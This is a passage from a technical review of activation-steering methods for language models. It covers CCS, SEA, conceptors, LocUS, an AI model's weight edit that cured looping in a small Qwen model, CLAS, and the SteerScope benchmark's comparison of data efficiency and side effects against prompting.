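An ablation on AxBench separates the effects of the method's two parts. Projecting the shift δ raised its score by 0.17 to 0.19 points. CCS's total gain over the ordinary average difference was 0.36 to 0.47 points, so at least about half of it came from measuring the shift from the grand mean. The ordinary vector is the difference between the target and a set of texts without any concept, so it includes whatever distinguishes texts about a specific concept from texts in general. The grand mean averages over many concepts, so subtracting it removes much of that.

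The tuned settings also suggest that removing confounds is not the whole explanation. Cross-validation chose r = 0 for three of the seven emotions on Llama and two of the five traits on Gemma. At r = 0, the other concepts' scatter has no effect on A, and the projection keeps only the directions in which the target's own activations lie furthest from the grand mean.

TruthfulQA raises a similar doubt. If truthful and untruthful answers are the only two classes, the grand mean lies halfway between their averages, which are at δ and −δ from it. The term δδᵀ then appears in both scatter matrices, and

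A = Σ_t − rΣ_o + (1 − r)δδᵀ

where Σ_t and Σ_o are the covariance matrices within the two classes. Cross-validation chose r = 1 in five of six cases, which makes the last term zero. The projection then keeps directions in which truthful answers vary more than untruthful ones, regardless of where their averages lie. On Llama, the score still rose from 51.8 without steering to 80.3. Why this choice of directions should help so much with truthfulness is unclear.

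### SEA without its own settings

Qiu and colleagues reported small gains for SEA, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In this comparison, SEA barely differed from the unedited model on Llama and Qwen as well as on Gemma. On personality, it scored 67.8 on Llama and 68.3 on Qwen, compared with 66.9 and 67.7 for the unedited models. On emotion, it scored 17.7 and 20.9, compared with 16.5 and 19.7. Averaged over the three models, SEA's gains were 1% on personality, 6% on emotion and 35% on AxBench, though the AxBench gain is only about 0.06 points on a scale of 0 to 2. Choosing the best of about ten strengths on the same prompts can produce a gain of that size by chance.

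On Qwen, SEA's published sample replies for an AxBench concept and for extraversion matched the unedited model's word for word. For 23 of the 50 AxBench concepts on both Qwen and Gemma, the best setting mixed in only a tenth of SEA's edit.

Differences in set-up probably explain part of this. Xenos and colleagues used one layer per model, near the middle of the network, and apparently ran SEA there too, whereas Qiu and colleagues edited several layers, counting back from the last. The choice of activations may matter even more. CCS averages them over all tokens, and if Xenos and colleagues gave SEA the same averages, they used a setting in which Qiu and colleagues had found no effect. Developers of a new method also have less reason to look for the best settings for an older one.

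The tasks also disadvantage SEA because it works on components an activation already has. An AxBench task might ask for references to fishing in an answer about percentages, and if the activation has almost no component for fishing, doubling it adds almost nothing. Adding a vector does not have this limitation. A slight shift in probabilities can also change a multiple-choice score, whereas changing a written answer usually takes a larger edit.

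TruthfulQA is the fairest of the four tests because SEA's original experiments included it. On Gemma, SEA scored 79.7 and the unedited model 79.5. Qiu and colleagues had also found a very small gain on open-ended answers with their best multiple-choice setting. The comparison suggests that SEA needs careful set-up and has a small effect on open-ended text, but it doesn't show what SEA could do with several layers and its own choice of token.

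### Twenty turns and human raters

A steered reply becomes part of the input for the next turn, so damage can accumulate over a conversation. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns per method on Qwen3-8B, using five AxBench concepts and the same sequence of follow-up questions. A language model rated each reply, and the table shows the percentage scoring at least 1 out of 2, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

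| Method | On concept and fluent, start | On concept and fluent, end | Fluent, start | Fluent, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 93 | 80 | 98 | 83 |
| System prompt | 91 | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear-AcT | 52 | 37 | 83 | 76 |
| Average difference | 36 | 10 | 65 | 13 |
| SEA | 2 | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| Unedited model | 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

The average-difference vector made the model repeat text in loops. CCS did far better, though its fluency also fell. The system prompt kept the text fluent, but the concept gradually disappeared from it. With only 30 conversations, CCS's final nine-point lead over the system prompt could be due to chance. The test also did not score relevance after the first turn, so a model could keep bringing up islands whatever the user asked without losing points.

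Human ratings of single replies also favored CCS. Twenty-three people rated 296 replies for ten AxBench concepts without knowing which method had produced them. They ranked the five methods in the same order as the language model judge did, and both gave CCS an overall score of 1.01 out of 2. Linear-AcT came second, with at most 0.66 from either. However, people found CCS's replies less fluent than the unedited model's on about a third of the instructions and less relevant on about two fifths. Most replies had only one rater, and the sample left out concepts about code and mathematics.

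### How many concepts and how many examples

Xenos and colleagues used 20 AxBench concepts to test how many other concepts CCS needs, drawing up to 50 others at random. Adding five to ten gave most of the improvement. The average score was 0.811 with ten and 0.814 with 20, but it fell with 50. They suggest that a large pool adds noise or includes concepts related to the target.

The formula for two classes helps to explain why the first few other classes matter so much. When the only comparison texts are concept-free, any r above 1 makes the coefficient of δδᵀ negative, so CCS penalises the direction that separates the two classes. With q other classes whose averages all lie at −δ/q, the coefficient becomes 1 − r/q², so for q = 10 it is negative only when r exceeds 100.

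The texts for these other concepts count toward the data the method needs. At 72 texts per concept, the number that Yang and colleagues use, ten other concepts add 720 labelled examples. Someone steering only one concept has to collect or generate all of these, but anyone steering many concepts can reuse the same texts for each, so the extra data per concept is small.

The number of examples CCS needs per concept is less clear. Xenos and colleagues varied the number of other concepts but not the number of texts per concept, so their experiments don't support a claim that CCS works from a handful of examples. They also warn that the scatter matrices can become ill-conditioned with very little data, which means that small changes in the sample can greatly change the result.

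Estimating scatter takes more data than estimating an average because a small sample appears to vary strongly in meaningless directions. Suppose every coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional activation is independent noise with variance 1, so that the true variance is 1 in every direction. With ten examples, the sample's mean squared coordinate along the direction of any one example is at least about 4,096/10, or 410. The other concepts' texts have little scatter in that direction, so A ranks it highly even though it reflects only one text. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, which shrinks the effect but does not remove it.

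With few examples, the projection may also remove little. The shift δ is an average of the target's centred activations, so it lies in their span. If there are 32 or fewer target texts, k = 32 and r = 0, the projection keeps that whole span and returns δ unchanged. A larger r can still tilt the chosen directions away from what the other concepts share, but this requires enough texts for those concepts.

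### Other ways to clean a vector

A vector can also go wrong because many of its examples do not show the behaviour. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared a remedy for this with a projection that removes question content. They wanted a small reasoning model to recheck its work less often. An earlier method, SEAL, finds moments of rechecking by looking for words like "wait", which gave 541 examples from 100 mathematics problems. Zhuang and colleagues had the model continue ten times from just before each example, 5,410 continuations in all, and only 36 examples led to the same behaviour at least eight times. A vector from those 36 reached 49.6% accuracy on 500 test problems, compared with 42.6% for SEAL's vector from all 541 and an average of 42.5% for vectors from random sets of 36. Projecting out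 the four main directions of variation between questions raised SEAL's accuracy only to 44.2%, and combining the two methods gave 50.4%.

Conceptors keep the features that examples share instead of removing them. A conceptor is a soft projection, which shrinks each direction by a different amount:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

Here R is the average of hhᵀ over the examples and a is the aperture. A direction with mean square s keeps a share s/(s + a⁻²) of its length, so with a = 1 a direction with s = 4 keeps 80% and one with s = 0.25 keeps 20%. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho et al., 2026) built a conceptor from 100 contrastive pairs per concept, pooling both sides, and either replaced the activation h with a multiple of Ch or mixed the two. On 500 prompts with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a classifier rated the steered reply above the unsteered one for sentiment 68%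 of the time with the conceptor and 56% with an added vector. For political leaning the figures were 53% and 50%, a gap that could be chance. Mixing produced runaway, overlong text in 13% of the settings tried and replacement in 38%, compared with 30% for a version of the average-difference vector. Because it pools both sides, the conceptor makes text more political, for example, without specifying left or right. It also keeps stylistic features of the examples, which CCS tries to remove.

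LocUS uses a list of words to clean the average difference. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, took up to 512 examples of each kind and picked about 140 words whose frequencies differed most between the two sets. Each word has a direction in the model's final matrix. LocUS finds the attention heads whose outputs these directions describe best, projects each head's average difference onto 20 of the directions, and adds the result only at those heads. In Mistral 7B, LocUS cut toxic replies from 23.7% to 2.0%, while adding the ordinary average difference at every layer cut them to 6.0%. Both raised perplexity from 7.2 to 8.2. When steering film reviews to be negative, LocUS cut positive continuations from 63.0% to 0.9% but raised perplexity from 6.8 to 11.6. The ordinary vector cut them only to 25.4% but raised perplexity only to 6.9. Neither method reduced flattery in Llama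 3.1 8B. LocUS suits only behaviours that show up in the choice of words. Because the words come from the same examples as the vector, an accidental topic can also enter the list unless someone deletes its words by hand.

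## GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

CCS and LocUS clean a direction after someone has collected the examples. Another option is to write examples that differ in little besides the behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, did this in autumn 2026, when Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked it to make a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra got its direction from four pairs of short texts, but it needed many more trials to work out how to use it.

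### From looping text to a weight edit

Qwen3.5-0.8B can reason at length before it answers, but it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's prompt mentioned that looping might be an issue but didn't specify a remedy. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the small model for up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of practice problems or texts, but it could not use gradients.

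According to *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), Astra first confirmed that the model looped, then wrote four pairs of texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. The loop direction u is the mean activation over all tokens in the looping texts minus the mean over all tokens in the productive texts, taken at one layer and scaled to length one.

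Astra then edited W, the last matrix of the MLP, in layers 15 and 19. Each column w of W is the output vector of one neuron. The edit changes a column to

w′ = w − α(uᵀw)u

With α = 1 this removes the component along u, as ProFS does. A larger α reverses it. If a column's coordinate along u is 2, α = 6 makes it −10. Astra tried several versions, each on a fresh batch of training problems from GSM8K and MATH:

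| α | Columns edited in each of layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| – | none | about 9 |
| 1 | all 3,584 | 33 |
| 2 | all 3,584 | 43 |
| 3 | all 3,584 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 | 55 |

As a control, Astra also tried a random direction, which reached only 12.5%.

The final edit used the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most strongly along u on looping text. It changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model's total. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell to 33.1%.

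Astra found u in 15 minutes. Choosing the columns and α took about eight hours and 28 forward passes, most of them on problems with known answers, so the eight short texts are a small part of the data used for the edit.

### Why the edit is activation steering

Takehi and colleagues call what Astra did weight-space programming. They describe its skill with weights as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms" and predict that language models will soon optimise networks by reasoning about their weights. Wang and colleagues replied that the Qwen edit is a known kind of activation steering, combined with clever use of synthetic data.

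The algebra is short. With x for the neuron values and h = Wx for the MLP's output, replacing W with W′ = (I + vuᵀ)W gives

h′ = W′x = Wx + v(uᵀWx) = h + (uᵀh)v

This is one of the basic affine edits. It adds v, scaled by uᵀh, to the activation h, so the strength of the push depends linearly on h. When Astra's edit covers every column, it is this edit with v = −αu.

The final version covers only 64 of 3,584 columns, so the formula needs a small change. Let S be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each edited column and 0 for the rest. Then

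h′ = h + (cᵀx)u, where c = −αSWᵀu

The direction is still fixed, but the strength is now a linear function of the neuron values x, so it can differ between two inputs with the same output h. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), three neurons have the columns (2, 1), (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the edit changes only the first column, with α = 6. Before the edit, x = (1, 1, 0) and x = (0, 0, 1) both give (3, 1). After it, the first gives (−4.2, −8.6) and the second still gives (3, 1).

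Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, recovered this formula from the released weights with an error of 0.2 to 0.3%. Before the edit, the 64 neurons' output along u was 56% larger on looping text than on finished reasoning in layer 15, and 42% larger in layer 19. The edit therefore pushes about two thirds as hard on finished reasoning as it does during loops.

The equivalence establishes what the edit computes, but not how much skill it took to find. Goedecke (2026) argued in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent researcher would have followed the same steps. Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the post treats two different abilities as one. In some of the post's experiments, Astra only read printed weights, for example to name the game a network played, while for Qwen it wrote programs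 and ran the model.

Barry's results also count against the stronger claim. Once the direction is known, choosing c is a problem that a standard algorithm can solve. Barry labelled tokens in the model's own outputs as looping or productive, then looked for the c with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

cᵀx ≤ −δ on looping tokens

|cᵀx| ≤ ε on productive tokens

with a penalty for each violation, since no c satisfies all of them. This is a linear program, and solving it takes about a minute. Keeping eight columns per layer and solving again gave an edit with an eighth as many changed weights as Astra's and about the same scores. Astra still deserves credit for diagnosing the fault and designing and testing a repair by itself, but for this repair conventional algorithms do as well.

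### Written pairs against the model's own text

Wang and colleagues report that the direction built from Astra's short synthetic texts was substantially more effective than one built from Qwen's real outputs. Barry tested the same choice independently by building a second direction from tokens in the model's own outputs that a simple repetition detector had labelled as looping or productive. The figures are percentages.

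| Edit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, direction from Astra's texts | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from real outputs | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

Astra's texts gave about four points more than real outputs on both mathematics tests and slightly less on IFEval. The advantage is modest, since real outputs still gave 91% of the MATH-500 gain. It may be larger with Astra's own formula, where u sets both the direction and the strength, so a poor u can make both worse. Barry's program refits the strength for each direction, using labelled real outputs in both cases.

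One explanation for the advantage is that written pairs hold more things constant. In real outputs, loops come late and probably more often on hard problems, while Barry's productive tokens come from well before any loop. So the difference between the averages includes position in the output and difficulty as well as repetition. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, as with the anger texts about traffic. Astra's two versions of the same reasoning have the same topic and difficulty.

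The same control would explain why four pairs were enough. By the error formula for averages, four pairs give a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction only if the noise ratio r is below about 0.9. Braun's best multiple-choice datasets had an r of roughly 3, but pairs that repeat the same reasoning, averaged over all their tokens, could plausibly have an r that low. Alternatively, a text written to loop may repeat itself more blatantly than a real looping text, which would strengthen the signal without removing any confound.

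*VERS* (2026), which built directions to reduce self-doubt in a reasoning model, offers some evidence that controlling how the data is built matters more than how much there is. A direction from 297 reasoning traces cut the number of detected doubting paragraphs from 13.46 to 0.52. A direction from a single trace worked about as well, although the test was too small to rank the variants. The wording of the template used to build the directions mattered more. Five paraphrases of one template gave directions with an average pairwise cosine of only 0.75.

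Pairs written to isolate one trait can still differ in other ways. In *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 edited the same Qwen model for tasks with images. The visual mathematics test cut replies off at 256 tokens, so Claude built a direction for conciseness from pairs of long replies and short rewrites. The first version also made the model skip its reasoning, and accuracy on practice problems fell from 26.6% to 14.1%. After Claude corrected the pairs and added a gate, the edit raised accuracy on held-out practice problems by 4.3 points, but accuracy on a separate, harder test set still fell from 24.8% to 17.1%.

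None of these results isolates the cause of Astra's advantage. A direct test would be to build pairs from real outputs, matched for problem and position in the text, and check whether the advantage disappears.

### Learning how hard to push

Wang and colleagues also replaced Astra's formula for the strength with a trained "sensing vector", keeping the direction fixed, and found that this improved the edit further. Two of the four had already used the idea in April 2026, as Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, describe. Their method, CLAS, edits the residual stream after every layer:

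h′ = h + (cᵀh + c₀)d

where d is a steering vector of length one and c and c₀ set the strength. With c = 0 this is ordinary steering with a fixed strength for each layer. Astra's edit has no constant term and acts inside the MLP at two layers, but otherwise has the same form.

CLAS finds d from 50 to 200 prompts, each labelled for whether it contains the concept. It then keeps d and the model fixed and fits c and c₀ by gradient descent on ten prompts, each with a full completion, to raise the probability of the completion's tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, c and c₀ contain 131,104 numbers in total.

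Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks, with 50 test prompts each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS | Fixed strength, random direction | CLAS, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 22.9 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1 | 86.5 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 83.6 | 24.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 88.0 | 35.6 | 65.6 |

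CLAS improved most over a fixed strength at avoiding repetition, a task that bears directly on Astra's problem. It averaged 93.8% over the four models, compared with 58.5% for a fixed strength. For changes of tone or style, a fixed strength did about as well. CLAS was also compared with LoRA, which was trained on the same ten completions but without the labelled prompts. CLAS did better in the three larger models, but in the 1-billion-parameter model, the closest in size to Astra's target, LoRA scored 62.4% and CLAS 58.3% on the ten tasks compared.

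When their strength was trained, random directions were competitive with the proper directions on six tasks, including repetition. A good score from a trained sensing vector is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself represents looping. Astra's own random control barely helped, and this result is more informative because nothing in the control's formula could adapt to a bad direction.

Stopping the loops also does not require varying the steering strength. Syed trained a small set of weights by gradient descent on the model's own correct answers and found that the core of the edit acts almost like a constant. On 96 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, adding three fixed vectors to the original model raised accuracy from 11.5% to 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the weight edit they approximated.

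### A failure that was easy to isolate

Much of the rise on MATH-500 came from the model finishing its answers. The unedited model scored 41.0% in Syed's tests with its thinking mode off. Fifty training examples were enough for a gradient edit to reach about 40% with thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens.

With the full limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's run, against 45.7% for the best gradient edit at full strength. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the gradient edit 39.5%. Adding a larger gradient edit at half strength to Astra's raised the score to 62.2%, though Syed chose that strength using the test problems. Astra's edit seems to leave more of the long reasoning intact, but it uses about 22,000 tokens per answer.

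Quite different changes also reduce the looping. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% by changing its output stage. Claude rescaled the final activations, which makes word choice more random, and adjusted the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. The rescaling alone reached 20.9% to 22.1%. A large gain on this model therefore does not show that Astra's u causes the looping.

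In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with Astra, running it three times for mathematics on the same small model, and got gains of 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points. In Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored 97.7% on MATH-500, the best candidate lost 0.35 points and Astra kept the original weights. Takehi and colleagues had seen almost no gain on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and concluded that editing could remove an obstacle but not add a missing ability.

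*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from tasks other than looping. Editors given only a task description and unlabelled inputs could write their own examples and reach 93% on unseen items, against 94% with labels. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the six completed edits averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA. Those tasks, like looping, have outcomes that are easy to specify and check. Writing an honest and a dishonest answer that match in every other respect is much harder than writing a paragraph with and without repetition, and Astra's edit provides no evidence that four pairs would be enough for honesty.

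## SteerScope: 23 methods at different data budgets

The researchers who introduced the methods above each chose their own tasks, models and sample sizes, so it is hard to tell which method needs the least data. In October 2026 Yang and colleagues published SteerScope, a benchmark that tests 23 methods on the same concepts with the same examples, at several data budgets. It does not include SEA, ProFS, CCS, AlphaSteer or FineSteer.

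### AxBench and the lead of prompting

SteerScope takes its main task from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering towards given concepts. The AxBench paper found that prompting did best and that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoder features. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) lists AxBench scores for two Gemma-2 models, on a scale from 0 to 2. DiffMean is the average-difference vector, and full fine-tuning updates all the weights.

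| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

AxBench checked the language model that gives these scores by having five people each rate 30 steered replies. The model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as well as the people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57). A single score is therefore unreliable, but averages over hundreds of replies are steadier.

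Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor labels for their features. They matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and chose a steering strength for each feature. With labels from several of the forums, the features steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA's score there, 0.602, was not high, and prompting still worked better.

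Their procedure also requires at least 50 posts for each tag and keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags. It shows that some features steer well towards the concepts they match. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a feature that does so, and the tagged posts are labelled data too.

### Six learned edits

Most of SteerScope's stronger steering methods are learned interventions. Six of them matter most for the question of data:

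- ReFT-r1 learns one direction for two purposes, detecting a concept in text and making the model express it. It trains on texts with and without the concept.
- LoReFT learns a small subspace and the coordinates that an activation should have inside it. Its edit is h′ = h + U(Wh + b − Uᵀh), where the columns of U span the subspace, Uᵀh gives the current coordinates and Wh + b gives the new ones. Yang and colleagues use four columns at each of four layers, edit only the first five and last five tokens of the prompt, and train on texts that show the concept.
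- RePS learns a vector from preferences, much as DPO learns weights, with texts that show the concept as the preferred ones.
- A-PSR learns a direction at every layer, along with a gate that sets the strength for each token from the current activation. It aims to imitate the effect of a prompt, so its training also uses a written prompt for the concept.
- HyperSteer trains a second network that reads a description of the concept and outputs a steering vector.
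- FLAS also trains one network for all concepts. The network computes a direction of movement, and the code moves the activation in three steps, asking for a new direction after each.

### How SteerScope measures the need for data

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how strongly replies express the concept, 11 measure side effects, one measures transfer to other languages, and two measure dependence on data. The full training set has 144 labelled examples for each of 500 concepts. For the data tests, Yang and colleagues used 50 concepts and built each edit from 6, 12, 36, 72 or all 144 examples per concept.

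Let ΔO(n) be the average rise in the AxBench score over the unsteered model when each edit comes from n examples. Sample efficiency is the share of the full-data rise that n examples recover, in per cent:

Eff(n) = 100 × ΔO(n) / ΔO(144)

They report it only if ΔO(144) is at least 0.1, because dividing by a number near zero gives unstable results.

The other metric, sample sensitivity, measures how much it matters which examples one happens to have. Yang and colleagues drew five different sets of 24 examples for each concept and computed the standard deviation SD_c of the five gains. Sensitivity is the average over the 50 concepts:

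S = (1/50) Σ SD_c

All the data tests use one fixed strength per method, chosen for the best average score when the edits come from the full data. An edit from six examples therefore uses a strength that took far more data to choose. Vectors from few pairs usually work best at lower strengths, so the curves probably understate how well some methods could do with little data.

The published settings fix the number of passes over the data, so smaller datasets also mean fewer training updates. ReFT-r1 makes three passes in batches of six, which gives 72 updates with 144 examples but only three with six examples. If Yang and colleagues kept these settings at every budget, ReFT-r1's weak results on small datasets may come partly from too little training. A-PSR would be less affected because it makes 15 passes in batches of one.

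### Gains with 24 examples and with 144

On the larger model, HyperSteer and DiffMean kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few examples. A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data to come near their full results. Yang and colleagues plot the results for each data budget without printing the values, but they report exact gains at 24 examples in their sensitivity test and gains with the full data in the English part of their language test. The table lists both gains and their ratio, a rough estimate of the share of its full effect that each method keeps with 24 examples.

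| Method | 2B, 24 examples | 2B, 144 examples | Share (%) | 9B, 24 examples | 9B, 144 examples | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.95 | 66 | 0.91 | 1.18 | 78 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.88 | 61 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 64 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 49 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 14 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.58 | 43 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 78 |
| RePS | 0.20 | 0.63 | 32 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 66 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 23 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 40 |
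| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.62 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 20 |
| DiffMean | 0.03 | 0.22 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 60 |
| Prompting (no examples) | 0.79 | 0.84 | – | 1.06 | 1.03 | – |

The shares are approximate because the two tests differ in their instructions and in how the model picks its tokens. These differences change the gains of methods that use no training examples by up to 0.08 points, which is a lot for DiffMean but little for A-PSR.

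Even so, the figures suggest a different reading from the curves. With 24 examples on the 9-billion-parameter model, A-PSR had recovered about as large a share of its full result as HyperSteer had, and probably a larger share than DiffMean. A-PSR's disadvantage on that model must therefore lie mostly at smaller budgets. On the 2-billion-parameter model, DiffMean with 24 examples achieved less than half of its full result, even if the whole 0.08 is added to its gain. DiffMean therefore did well with little data only on the 9-billion-parameter model.

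A normalised share also doesn't show how small DiffMean's full effect is. With all the data, DiffMean raised the smaller model's concept score by 0.31 points, while LoReFT raised it by 1.21. The overall gains, which also account for relevance and fluency, were 0.22 and 0.88. With 24 examples, LoReFT's overall gain fell by about 40% to 0.53, which was still more than twice DiffMean's gain with six times as much data.

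At 24 examples, A-PSR, LoReFT, HyperSteer, RePS and ReFT-r1 were ahead of DiffMean on both models. If DiffMean ever leads them, it does so with fewer than 24 examples. ReFT-r1's lead on the larger model was only 0.02 points, so a different set of examples could easily reverse that order. FLAS and LoRA were ahead of DiffMean on the smaller model but behind it on the larger one, where they must overtake it somewhere between 24 and 144 examples.

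LoRA's gain of 0.09 on the larger model is surprisingly low, given that it gained 0.39 on the smaller one from the same number of examples. Its learning rate was more than five times as high on the larger model, and a different setting might have helped. Adila and colleagues found trained activation edits more accurate than LoRA on ordinary fine-tuning tasks. The edits came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning with 0.04% as many trained parameters. But training fewer parameters doesn't necessarily require fewer examples. In SteerScope, LoRA had many more parameters than ReFT-r1, yet LoRA gained nearly four times as much from 24 examples on the smaller model.

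On the smaller model, DiffMean's sample sensitivity was only 0.039, compared with 0.119 for A-PSR and 0.124 for LoReFT, because DiffMean had little effect. A control that computed the vector after shuffling the labels had a similarly low sensitivity of 0.034 and no gain. Relative to average gain, DiffMean's sensitivity was the highest of the three, at 147%, compared with 19% for A-PSR and 23% for LoReFT.

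Prompting needs no labelled examples, and no edit built from 24 examples beat it on either model. With 144 examples, A-PSR beat prompting on both models, and LoReFT beat it on the smaller one. In SteerScope, then, an edit can need less data than fine-tuning and still do worse than a prompt. *On representation steering* (2025) recommends starting any study of steering with a prompting baseline, and warns against calling one-direction steering efficient "in a hand-wavy way".

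### What HyperSteer learns from other concepts

HyperSteer's result with few examples depends on training across many concepts. In Sun and colleagues' best version, HyperSteer's network starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with the later layers removed. It takes as input the description of the concept and, through attention, the model's activations on the user's prompt. A final MLP outputs the steering vector, and gradient descent adjusts the whole network to make the desired replies more probable.

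Their largest training set had about 16,000 concepts with 72 prompts each, or more than a million training examples. They then tested the network on 500 concepts from training and 500 it had never seen:

| Network reads | 2B, seen concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, seen concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Description and text of the prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
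| Description and the model's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

Without any examples of the new concepts, the best version scored 82% as high on them as on seen concepts in the smaller model, and 86% as high in the larger. On both models, it also scored higher on new concepts than ReFT-r1 did after training on them. Six examples of a concept may therefore add little to what such a network can already do from a description.

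The ability to handle new concepts comes from training on many others. The score on new concepts rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying that number by the same factor. Some of the ability also comes from the steered model's pretraining. In a small test on ten concepts, a network that started from random weights scored 0.582 on new concepts, against 0.623 for one that started from a copy of the model.

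Yang and colleagues trained their four-layer HyperSteer network jointly across concepts. They do not clearly state how many concepts they used in the runs with few examples. At six examples per concept, the total would be 300 if they used the 50 concepts in the data tests, or 3,000 if they used all 500. Either way, HyperSteer had at least 50 times as many examples to learn from as DiffMean, which built each vector from one concept's six examples.

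However, sharing a network does not guarantee data efficiency. FLAS also trains across concepts, yet it kept the smallest share of any learned method in the table on the smaller model and nearly the smallest on the larger, possibly because it has to learn to move an activation from any starting point over several steps, which is harder than learning a single shift. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

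The joint training can save computation when there are many concepts to steer. Sun and colleagues found that HyperSteer needed less computation to reach a given loss as they added concepts, while ReFT-r1 needed about the same amount.

### Side effects compared with prompting

The AxBench score counts only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. SteerScope adds nine measures, which cover language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, exact instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests. For each of the 11 measures, Yang and colleagues compute how much steering worsens the score as a fraction of its range, then average the results.

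At the strength with the best AxBench score, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. Its average side effect was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger, so the 11 scores worsened by an average of about 11 and 12 percentage points. This average can hide a severe problem, because losing 60 percentage points each on relevance and fluency and nothing elsewhere would also give 0.11.

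Across all methods and strengths, Yang and colleagues found no steering edit that made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did and had smaller side effects. Methods that fit their edit by gradient descent generally did better than closed-form ones. For any one method, a stronger effect mostly came with more damage.

This result does not show that prompting is better in general, because A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than the main prompt, though it also did more damage. Which one is preferable depends on how much damage a user will accept for a stronger effect.

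The result could also depend on how much each side effect counts. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the 11 measures and checked whether any setting of any other method beat prompting on both counts. When all weightings were equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figures dropped to 89% and 92%. A user who cares about only one or two side effects therefore has a fair chance of finding something better than a prompt.

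Random weights cannot correct a flaw in the measures themselves. A model damaged by steering may answer almost at random, which would lower its bias score, or write nonsense that a judge counts as safe. Both would count as improvements and offset real losses elsewhere in the average.

The task also favours prompting. Each AxBench concept comes with a short description, and Jørgensen and Hansen point out that chat models have already learned to follow instructions such as "write about baseball". The ranking could differ for behaviours that are hard to put into an instruction, or that a model fails to show even when told to. In Xenos and colleagues' comparison, CCS lost to prompting on AxBench but did better on truthfulness, personality and emotion.

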